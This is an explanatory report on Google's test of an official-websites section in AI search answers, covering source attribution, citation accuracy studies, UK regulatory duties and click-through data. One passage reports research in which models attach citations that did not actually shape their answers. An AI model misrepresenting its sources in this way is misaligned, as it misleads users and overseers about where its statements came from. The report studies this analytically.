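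The official-websites section is closer to the panel than to an inline link, since its links sit above the whole answer. Digital Matters tells site owners that the section may help if their site is the only place to do a task, which describes a destination. The navigational card that Schwartz reported in December is an even clearer example of a destination, because it can appear without an AI answer, in which case there is nothing to attribute.

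### When an official site is a primary source

A primary source is the body or document where a piece of information originates. For a fee, a deadline or an administrative rule, that is usually the authority's own site. If the State Department's page and a newspaper disagree about the price of a passport, the newspaper is almost certainly wrong, because people have to pay the department's price. The main exceptions are outdated pages and pages that simplify a law, for which the law itself is the primary source.

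A company's site is the primary source for a product's price, its warranty and the text of a recall notice. But the company is an interested party on whether the product is safe, because an unfavorable answer would reduce its sales. Someone asking about safety also needs information from a regulator or an independent laboratory, even if the company's site is official.

The airline refund in Google's screenshot falls between the two. The airline is the primary source for how to file a claim with it. But it has money at stake in how much it owes the passenger, and its page might mention vouchers well before any right to cash. That is another reason to make the regulator the second official link.

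Governments can also be interested parties. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that generative search engines cite, lists whitehouse.gov among the 25 most-cited domains. The White House is the primary source for the text of an executive order, but it is a poor choice as the only source on whether the order worked.

Google's criterion for the section is that a task or exact fact is found on only one or two official sites. This should mostly select searches where the official site is the primary source. For example, "Has the manufacturer recalled this car seat?" might qualify, but "Is this car seat safe?" should not, because many organizations test car seats.

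### What a link explanation reveals

According to reporters, the link explanations cover why a page is useful, not how Google chose it. An explanation like "Renew your permit online" is useful and easy to check, because anyone can open the page and see whether it offers renewals. But it doesn't show how the system found the page, which other pages it considered, or whether the page contributed to the answer.

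Even an explanation that sounds like the reason a page was chosen might not be the real reason. For example, the text might read "The State Department issues US passports," which is true and a good reason to link to the department. But the system might have picked the page because most earlier searchers clicked on it, and a model might have written the sentence afterward.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies the same problem in citations. It uses a definition under which a citation is faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model can write an answer from memory and cite a document that supports the answer but did not influence it. In principle, a researcher can test for this by removing the document and running the question again. If the model still writes the same sentence, the document probably didn't influence it.

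Unfaithful citations appear to be common. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The models wrote the answer first and then attached whichever passage looked close enough. They also compared an ordinary instruction-trained model with three search agents that developers had made by training it further and rewarding correct answers. The extra training evidently didn't make citations more faithful, since the agents cited unfaithfully about as often as the original model, and one did slightly worse.

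This experiment used free computing resources and did not involve Google's products, so the one-in-seven rate may not apply to AI Mode. It also tested citations, whereas a link explanation is a sentence about a page. Nobody appears to have tested whether Google's link explanations match its reasons for choosing the links, and outsiders would struggle to because they can't remove a page from Google's index and rerun the search.

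How much this matters depends on who is asking. An applicant who wants to confirm a passport fee only needs a page that states the fee, whether or not the model used that page. A newspaper whose reporting was used in an answer without credit has a real complaint, even if every link in the answer supports the text. Anyone tracing an error also needs to know what the model used.

### How often the cited pages support the answer

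The most detailed measurement so far is of AI Overviews. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the text into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages the overview cited:

- The cited pages directly stated 84.6% of the claims, and supported another 4.4% in broader or vaguer terms.
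- For 7.0% of the claims, none of the cited pages contained the information.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims.
- For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

About 11% of claims therefore lacked proper support. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another named AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but the cited pages mentioned the festival's official site and the reseller StubHub, not AXS.

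The true rate is probably somewhat lower than 11%. The researchers could not read videos and social media posts, and the rate would fall to about 5.3% if those sources supported every claim they might have supported. Weather pages had often changed by the time the software saved them, which made correct forecasts look wrong. The model's checking seems reliable, since two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and their final labels matched 98.

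The study is less informative about individual links. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the pages an overview cited, so a sentence counted as supported even if the link beside it led to the wrong page. They also did not test whether the model had used the pages. Their sample came from trending searches, over half about sports and only 5.3% about law and government, so it contains few of the tasks the official-websites section is for.

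Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of cited sites was largely independent of how accurately overviews represented them. This matters for the October test because putting a more authoritative link at the top of an answer would not necessarily make the sentences below it more accurate.

Older tests produced much worse figures, but they are mostly of historical interest. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. In a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. Both tests included Google's Gemini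 chatbot, but neither covered AI Mode or AI Overviews, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The percentages are also of whole answers, which can fail because of a single bad citation, so they are not comparable with the 11% of claims.

The 2026 figures don't transfer directly to AI Mode either, since it may use a different model from AI Overviews.

### How often AI answers cite official sites

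Most of the evidence on official sources is about health, where government sites compete with commercial publishers and hospitals. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to questions about mental health, sorted the citations in English answers by type of source. Google's AI Overviews cited government and public bodies least often of the three products:

| Share of English citations | Google AI Overviews | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
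|---|---|---|---|
| Government or public bodies | 14.2% | 26.4% | 20.9% |
| Academic sources and journals | 18.0% | 22.3% | 24.3% |
| Commercial health sites | 25.7% | 22.7% | 18.0% |

Government pages aren't always the best source on mental health, so a low share is not necessarily a fault. A low share would be more worrying for a question about how to get treatment from a public health service.

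*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared AI Overviews with ordinary Google results for medical questions. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results. Government health services and academic health systems appeared more often in the ordinary results, and commercial publishers appeared more often in the overviews. A user who reads only the overview may therefore miss an official page that Google ranks highly.

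That seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues, who found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were more credible on average than the rest of the first page. Much of that difference comes from comparing the overviews with the whole first page, where half the links went to social media, video and forum sites. The top three ordinary results were slightly more credible than the sites cited in the overviews, and the top five were almost level with them. The credibility scores also left out many sites that organizations run themselves, such as nfl.com, so they are a poor guide to how AI Overviews treat official sites.

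Individual government sites are rarely among the most cited. In Xu and colleagues' sample, the top five sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today. YouTube, which Google owns, also came first for US health searches in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), which compares Google's AI Overviews with similar summaries from the Chinese search engine Baidu. It is hard to tell from a YouTube address whether a source is official, because a health ministry and a supplement seller can both have a channel there.

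A government web address can also mislead readers about who wrote a page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, PubMed Central is the most-cited government site, with 3.3% of all citations, ahead of the US Environmental Protection Agency with 1.4%. PubMed Central is a government archive of research papers, most of which the government did not write. Counting .gov links therefore overstates how often an AI answer relies on the government's own statements.

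None of these studies measured how often AI Mode cites the responsible authority when someone asks about a fee, deadline or application. That figure is needed to judge how much the official-websites section adds.

### Does the section improve attribution?

The argument that it does is that the section can supply official pages that AI answers leave out. If an answer about a passport fee relies on a travel blog, an official link above it gives the user the primary source, which is arguably better than an accurate citation of the blog. Users also don't have to work out which of eight or so links is official. The section could help with tasks such as buying tickets, too. With the Coachella answer, a link to the festival's own site would have taken a buyer to a safe place to get tickets, even with the unsupported sentence about AXS still in the text.

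The section arguably leaves attribution unchanged because it doesn't change the answer. The answer's sentences keep the same inline links, or none, and the blog may still be the real source of the fee. The official page might not contain the fact in question, as with the parking permit. Attribution could also get worse in practice, because readers could assume that text under an official link comes from the official body. Nobody has published a test of whether they do.

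The second case is stronger if attribution means showing which source a statement came from. The section usefully makes one kind of fact easier to verify, but the user still has to open the page and compare. Google could do more by also linking the sentence that states the fee to the official page, but only when that page contains the fee. The increase in inline links that Google announced in the same post therefore matters more for attribution than the official-websites section does, as long as the links go to pages that support the text.

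### What UK rules require

Google has had a legal duty to attribute content in its AI answers in the UK since 3 December 2026. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose special rules on the company. It imposed the first of these rules on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* is the binding text and runs until 10 October 2030 unless the regulator changes or revokes it.

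Under the notice, Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content in AI Overviews and AI Mode clearly and accurately, and must give users a clear way to reach it. Google may consider design, the wider user experience and the diversity of sources. The duty covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the website is based. Anyone who makes content available on the web counts as a publisher, so a government department has the same protection as a newspaper.

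Google also has to publish an account of how it meets the duty. According to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the account should cover how Google identifies which content to attribute, how it monitors accuracy, and how publishers can identify wrong attributions. Google can withhold details if publishing them might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it then has to tell the regulator what it left out and why.

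The CMA's final attribution duty is looser than some publishers wanted. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) reports that many consultation respondents asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard. Google argued that the duty was unnecessary because it already had an incentive to attribute. It objected in particular to draft guidance about sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer, which it feared could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable links. The CMA agreed that such sources are technically hard to identify and dropped the phrase. It also declined to prescribe a design. It decided against a special complaints process for wrong attributions, partly because Google's index covers billions of websites.

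The regulator made these decisions four months before Google announced the official-websites section, and the notice does not mention anything like it. Based on the duty's wording, the section would probably count toward it only when the answer uses content from the official page or a link explanation summarizes that page. The link is then a clear means to reach that content, and it is right beside the explanation, but it doesn't show which sentences in the answer came from the page.

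The section would not count as attribution for the other pages behind the answer. If the model took the parking fee from a newspaper, a link to the council would not credit the newspaper. The link could even count against Google if it led readers to credit the council with the newspaper's figure, since the notice requires attribution to be accurate. So Google can't meet the duty with official links alone. Google must also explain how it chooses content to attribute, but it isn't clear that this requirement covers how it decides that a site is official.

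It is not yet known whether Google met the December deadline. The CMA's page on the rules, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), was last updated on 4 August and contains no finding on compliance. Google has to submit periodic compliance reports.

### Opting out

The notice also requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI answers. Before June 2026, publishers could do this mainly through general search controls, which also affected ordinary search by removing a page or its snippet from Google's results. Google's new control is a switch in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. It covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google has promised that opting out will not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in Search, and the notice forbids Google from penalizing sites that opt out.

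Google plans to offer the control worldwide after its UK test. Under the notice, Google must let publishers withhold individual directories, not only whole sites, and from 3 March 2027 individual pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA page-level control was feasible but would take nine months.

A public authority that uses Google's switch to opt out also loses its links in AI answers, presumably including any in the official-websites section. A tax office, for example, might not want a model to paraphrase its rules, for fear of mistakes, but still want people to find its filing page. The CMA's rule covers the use of content for training and grounding, and doesn't obviously require Google to remove a bare link.

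Page-level control would partly solve this. The tax office could withhold its guidance but leave the filing page available, so an official link could still take people there.

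## How did observers receive the test, and does the evidence on clicks support them?

Most commentators wrote about Google's October announcement as a whole, and few gave an opinion on the official-websites section. Their main doubt was whether people would click the new links. On 1 December 2026, Google began showing site owners how many clicks its AI answers send them. The early figures vary widely from site to site, and none separates clicks on official links from clicks on other links.

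### Comments on the section itself

Digital Matters called the section the most useful of the October changes for nonprofits and associations, but also the least certain. It advised site owners to treat the section as a test.

Such organizations might gain from a section reserved for official sites, because it would put their sites first. A nurses' association may run the only site where members can renew a certificate, and a charity may be the only place to apply for its own grants. Larger publishers often explain these procedures at length, so an AI answer could link to them and leave out the association or charity.

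Other reporters described the section without judging it. Abu-Fadel gave it a paragraph but left it out of a later passage on what publishers might gain from inline links, news carousels and the clickable names on videos. The omission is reasonable in an article for the news business, since a newspaper is rarely the official site for a task. Schwartz included the section in a list of six changes and did not comment on it separately. Search Engine Journal's report, *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026), led with the inline links and the carousels.

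No publishers' association, government agency, consumer group or user who came across the section appears to have commented on it. This is probably weak evidence of its quality, since few people may have seen it. News publishers, who complain most about AI answers, have little to gain or lose from which site gets the link for renewing a passport. Passport offices have more at stake, but they don't depend on advertising and seldom comment on changes to Google's layout.

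### Comments on the whole announcement

Observers were mildly favorable about the usefulness of the full set of changes but skeptical about their effect on traffic. The most positive coverage was in Android Central, where Diaz (2026) wrote in *Only the facts* that searching with Google "gets a little better" and that more prominent links would let users check facts. Gangwar thought the changes could make AI Mode and AI Overviews more useful for both users and creators, but left open whether more inline links and carousels could make up for the substantial traffic that many publishers have lost since AI Overviews launched. Gangwar did not extend this doubt to the official-websites section, which the article described earlier.

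Schwartz was harsher, commending Google for trying but writing that it had changed these links "for the umpteenth time" and that its efforts to drive clicks seemed to keep failing. Schwartz added that Google should give site owners the click data if it wanted to prove otherwise. Google replied that it was still working with website owners to understand which figures would help them most, and would add more over time. Schwartz answered that site owners want clicks, and that clicks are also the most important measure in Google's own advertising business.

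At the time, Schwartz had only an impression that the redesigns were failing, and Google had released no figures to show that they were working. Abu-Fadel and Digital Matters were more careful: Abu-Fadel wrote that Google had not shown whether any of the changes would bring publishers more visitors, and Digital Matters wrote that displaying more links does not prove that sites get more clicks.

### Would people click an official link?

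The argument for the section is that people with a task reach the right site sooner. Two general observations support it. Digital Matters points out that people read from the top, so they are more likely to see a link in the first lines than in a list at the bottom. Google also found with its 2025 carousels that people are more likely to click a link when it has context, according to PPC Land's *google enhances ai mode with embedded links to boost web exploration*. The official-websites section has both advantages. However, those carousels sit partway through an answer, where a reader has already learned something about the subject. Outsiders also can't check Google's finding, because it comes from the company's own data.

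The counterargument is that people have little reason to leave AI Mode when the full answer is right below the links. Digital Matters attributes this doubt to an article Schwartz wrote for Search Engine Land on the day of the announcement. Search Engine Journal made a similar point about inline links in May 2026. It argued that putting a link next to the claim it supports may make people more inclined to click, but doesn't change how often they click nothing when the AI response has fully satisfied them.

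A written answer can't leave people "fully satisfied" when they need to complete a task such as renewing a passport, so the skeptical argument is weak for tasks. For the same reason, evidence from informational searches will tend to underestimate how often people with a task to finish click.

It is much stronger for exact facts, which people can read in the answer. A few will still click to check, probably more when a mistake would have serious consequences.

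Some searches fall in between. A person who asks "Can I renew my passport online?" may have a task in mind, but if the answer is no, they may have nothing to do on the renewal page. The State Department then loses a click that would have been a wasted visit for the applicant.

Even where people click, the section may not add many visits. Someone who has to renew a passport before a trip will almost certainly find the State Department's site eventually, through an inline link, an ordinary search result or a friend. The section could save that person several minutes, or keep them away from a private company that charges for the same form, without increasing the department's total clicks. A study of clicks would then show no effect, even though users were better off.

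Clicks could instead go up because the section was confusing. If it gave too little information about which of two links to use, people might click both.

### Are visits from AI answers better visits?

Google usually responds to complaints about lost traffic by saying that clicks from AI answers are more valuable. In its guide to optimizing websites for generative AI features, it tells site owners that they can reach people who "may be more inclined to engage" with a site, spend more time on its content, subscribe or buy something. A related argument concerns bounce clicks, in which somebody opens a page, finds it useless and goes straight back to the results. If AI Overviews mainly remove those clicks, publishers lose visits that had little value.

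The claim about longer visits could be true without AI answers benefiting any site. Suppose a page gets 100 visits, of which 60 last ten seconds and 40 last three minutes, for an average of 78 seconds. If the 60 people who wanted one quick fact get it from an AI answer and no longer visit, the average rises to 180 seconds, even though nobody stays longer and the page has lost 60% of its visitors. To show that AI answers bring better visitors, Google would have to show that the number of long visits went up, not just their share.

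Time on the page is also a poor measure for official sites. Somebody who opens a tax office's page, confirms a deadline and leaves after ten seconds has found what they needed, while somebody who spends 20 minutes there may be lost. A newspaper has good reason to want longer visits, but a passport office should want short ones that end in a completed application.

A study discussed in Search Engine Journal's May article provides some evidence against the bounce-click argument. In the study, removing AI Overviews did not measurably worsen people's experience of searching. According to the article, searching should have become noticeably worse if the overviews had mostly been saving people from pointless visits.

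This inference is fair, but it has two limits. A study may find no difference because its measure of experience is too blunt to detect a few seconds of annoyance. Also, removing an AI Overview takes away the whole answer, whereas the October test keeps the answer and adds links above it, so we can infer little from how well people manage without the answer about whether they would use an official link when both are there.

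Experiments like this are still more useful than simple comparisons between searches with and without AI Overviews, because Google decides which searches get an overview. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) found that the click-through rate on searches without one rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.2% that December and 3.8% in February 2026. That rate could have risen without any change in people's behavior if Google had added overviews mainly to searches that rarely led to clicks, since the remaining searches would have a higher average rate.

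The same problem would affect the official-websites section. Google shows the section for searches where people need a particular site, and those people would click more than average even without it. A high click-through rate would therefore partly reflect Google's choice of searches.

### What the first click data show

Google launched its AI performance report for site owners on 3 June 2026. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), the report covered impressions in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover. The same data went into the overall performance report. A site owner could therefore see how often AI answers linked to the site, but clicks from those answers were mixed in with all other clicks from Google Search.

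Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that on 1 December Google started adding clicks and click-through rates from AI features for sites worldwide, less than seven weeks after declining to commit to it. Regulation probably influenced the timing. The CMA's publisher rules in the UK require Google to give publishers these figures, and the main duties took effect two days later.

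Google presented the release as good news for websites. In its announcement, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), Google said that its AI features send billions of clicks to the web every week, and that half of the sites that get daily impressions in those features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall.

AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in mid-2026, so each billion weekly clicks comes to about 0.4 clicks per user per week, not counting people who use only AI Mode. Judging whether that is high would require knowing how many AI answers people saw and how many clicks the same searches would have produced without them.

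Several people checked the other claim against sites they had access to:

- Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, looked mainly at publishers. The rate in Search AI features was usually lower than the site's overall rate, though not always. On a typical site, AI features brought a noticeable minority of clicks from web search.
- Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported on a check of ten sites, where the combined rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode was less than half the rate from web search.
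- Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, found a rate of only 0.15% across ten or so sites, which had about 250,000 clicks from 165 million impressions. Individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%.
- Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, found that AI features beat regular search on most of the sites of one marketing agency's clients, which are small businesses.

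These results are more compatible than they look. Google gave every site equal weight, while a combined click rate weights sites by impressions, so the largest sites dominate it. In Schwartz's group, one site had 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, so the combined rate of 0.15% mostly reflects that site. By a rough calculation, its own rate was 0.11%, and the rate for all the others together was about 0.66%, or six times as high. Half of the ten sites were below 1%, and three were above 3.5%.

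Schwartz also polled people who work in search marketing. Those with a higher rate in their main report slightly outnumbered those with a higher rate in their AI report. That split is close to Google's 50%, although people chose whether to answer.

The type of site may explain part of the difference. A publisher mostly supplies information, which an AI answer can repeat, but people often have to use a small business's site to book an appointment or ask for a quote. Wilson-Beales's publishers did worse than Sanchez's small businesses, as would be expected if people click more when they need the site itself. By the same reasoning, official sites where people can complete a task should have a good click rate.

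This is only weak evidence, because both samples consist of sites that happened to be at hand and Sanchez's agency sells search marketing. Schwartz's trade news site doesn't fit the pattern, since its rate was 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% in Search as a whole. Schwartz concluded that the result depends on the query, the content and whether the AI response calls for a click.

None of these comparisons can show whether AI answers increase or reduce traffic. A site's overall click rate includes ordinary results near the bottom of the page, where few people look. A link in an AI answer can have a higher click rate than that average and still get fewer clicks than the site would have had at the top of a page without an AI answer. Wilson-Beales also says the reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

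Changes over time are also hard to interpret. On every site Wilson-Beales checked, AI impressions rose between the two periods compared, while the click-through rate fell on most of them. A falling rate does not necessarily mean that people were losing interest in the links. Seer Interactive warns about a case where impressions more than doubled because Google had begun linking to the site in more answers, while clicks stayed flat. The rate fell by more than half, although the site may have lost no visitors.

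### Why a site owner can't measure the section's effect

Site owners can't use Search Console to find out whether the official-websites section brings visitors, because it doesn't count clicks on the section's links separately. According to the help page for Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, written before the December update, owners can group the data by page, country, date and device. They can't group it by kind of link, so an official link at the top of an answer and an inline link in its last paragraph are counted in the same total. AI Overviews and AI Mode also share one report.

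The December update added query groups, which sort searches into topics. Google told site owners that it can't show individual AI searches for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. A council could use a query group to learn that its visitors were asking about parking permits, but the group would combine people who saw the section with people who didn't.

The report probably counts clicks on the section's links, but this isn't certain. Search Console leaves out experiments in Search Labs, Google's program for trying unfinished features, but nobody has described the official-websites section as a Labs experiment. Wilson-Beales found a similar uncertainty for news, because Google's help pages don't make clear whether the report includes headlines from the Top Stories box when that box appears inside an AI Overview. If it does, a publisher could mistake clicks on ordinary headlines for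 interest in AI citations.

An invented example shows what this means in practice. The town council of Millbrook wants to know whether the section has helped its page for renewing parking permits. It compares a month before the test with a month during it:

| Figures for the permit page | Before the test | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions in AI features | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Clicks from AI features | 200 | 360 |
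| Click-through rate in AI features | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| All clicks from Google Search, including AI features | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The click-through rate has gone up by 80%, which looks like a success for the section. But at least three explanations fit the numbers equally well:

- The section worked. It appeared in 2,000 of the 10,000 answers, and 10% of the people who saw it clicked, which makes 200 clicks. In the other 8,000 answers the old rate of 2% held, which makes 160.
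- The section never appeared. Many permits expired during the second month, so more of the people asking about them wanted to renew right away, and 3.6% of them used the inline links.
- The section never appeared, but Google moved its inline links higher in the answer, as it said in October that it would. More people saw them and clicked.

Impression counts don't help the council choose between these explanations. According to Google's help page, the chart counts two results from one site in an AI feature as a single impression. The page-level table combines data by page. If an answer already linked to the permit page, a second link to it in the official-websites section would probably add nothing to the count.

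The last row of the table shows that total clicks from Google stayed at 1,000, so clicks from outside the AI features must have fallen from 800 to 640, as many as the AI features gained. Even if the section produced all 160 extra AI clicks, they may have come only from people who would otherwise have used an ordinary search result. Or perhaps ordinary clicks were falling anyway, and the section made up for the loss. The council can't tell, because it doesn't know how many clicks it would have received that month without the test.

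Click-through rates can also be misleading, because a page's rate can fall while its visits rise. Suppose another council's page has 1,000 AI impressions and 50 clicks, a rate of 5%. The section then adds the page to 1,000 answers that didn't link to it before, and this brings 30 more clicks. The page now has 80 clicks from 2,000 impressions. Its rate has fallen to 4%, but it gets 60% more visitors from AI answers.

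In October, Digital Matters advised site owners to note October 15 in their records and watch impressions and clicks for their most important pages. This is a sensible way to spot a large change, and the December data make it easier, but it can't identify the cause because Google announced changes to several kinds of links at once. The navigational card that Google rolled out in AI Mode in early December is another possible cause for any organization that people search for by name.

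Wilson-Beales suggests checking for the Top Stories problem by searching for the topics of ten pages that do well and saving screenshots of where the links appear. A council could do the same. If the official-websites section appeared in several screenshots, the council would at least know it was in use, but its absence would prove little because the person searching might be outside the test.

Site owners have a similar problem when deciding whether to opt out of AI answers. Wilson-Beales recommends first adding up the clicks from AI features, but warns that this total is only the traffic at risk, because some readers would arrive through ordinary results instead. A council that gets 360 clicks a month from AI answers might lose all of them by opting out, or hardly any.

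Google can measure the effect much better because it knows which users saw the section and which links they clicked. If it shows the section to randomly selected people with suitable searches, it can compare them with similar people who didn't see it. Permit deadlines and changes to inline links would affect both groups alike. Google could also check whether clicks on official links replaced clicks elsewhere on the page.

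A small test would barely change the council's monthly click total. If the section appeared in 1% of the council's 10,000 AI answers, 100 people would see it. At a click-through rate of 10%, they would produce ten clicks instead of the usual two. The monthly total would rise from 200 to 208, but it would commonly vary by about 14 in either direction by chance alone.
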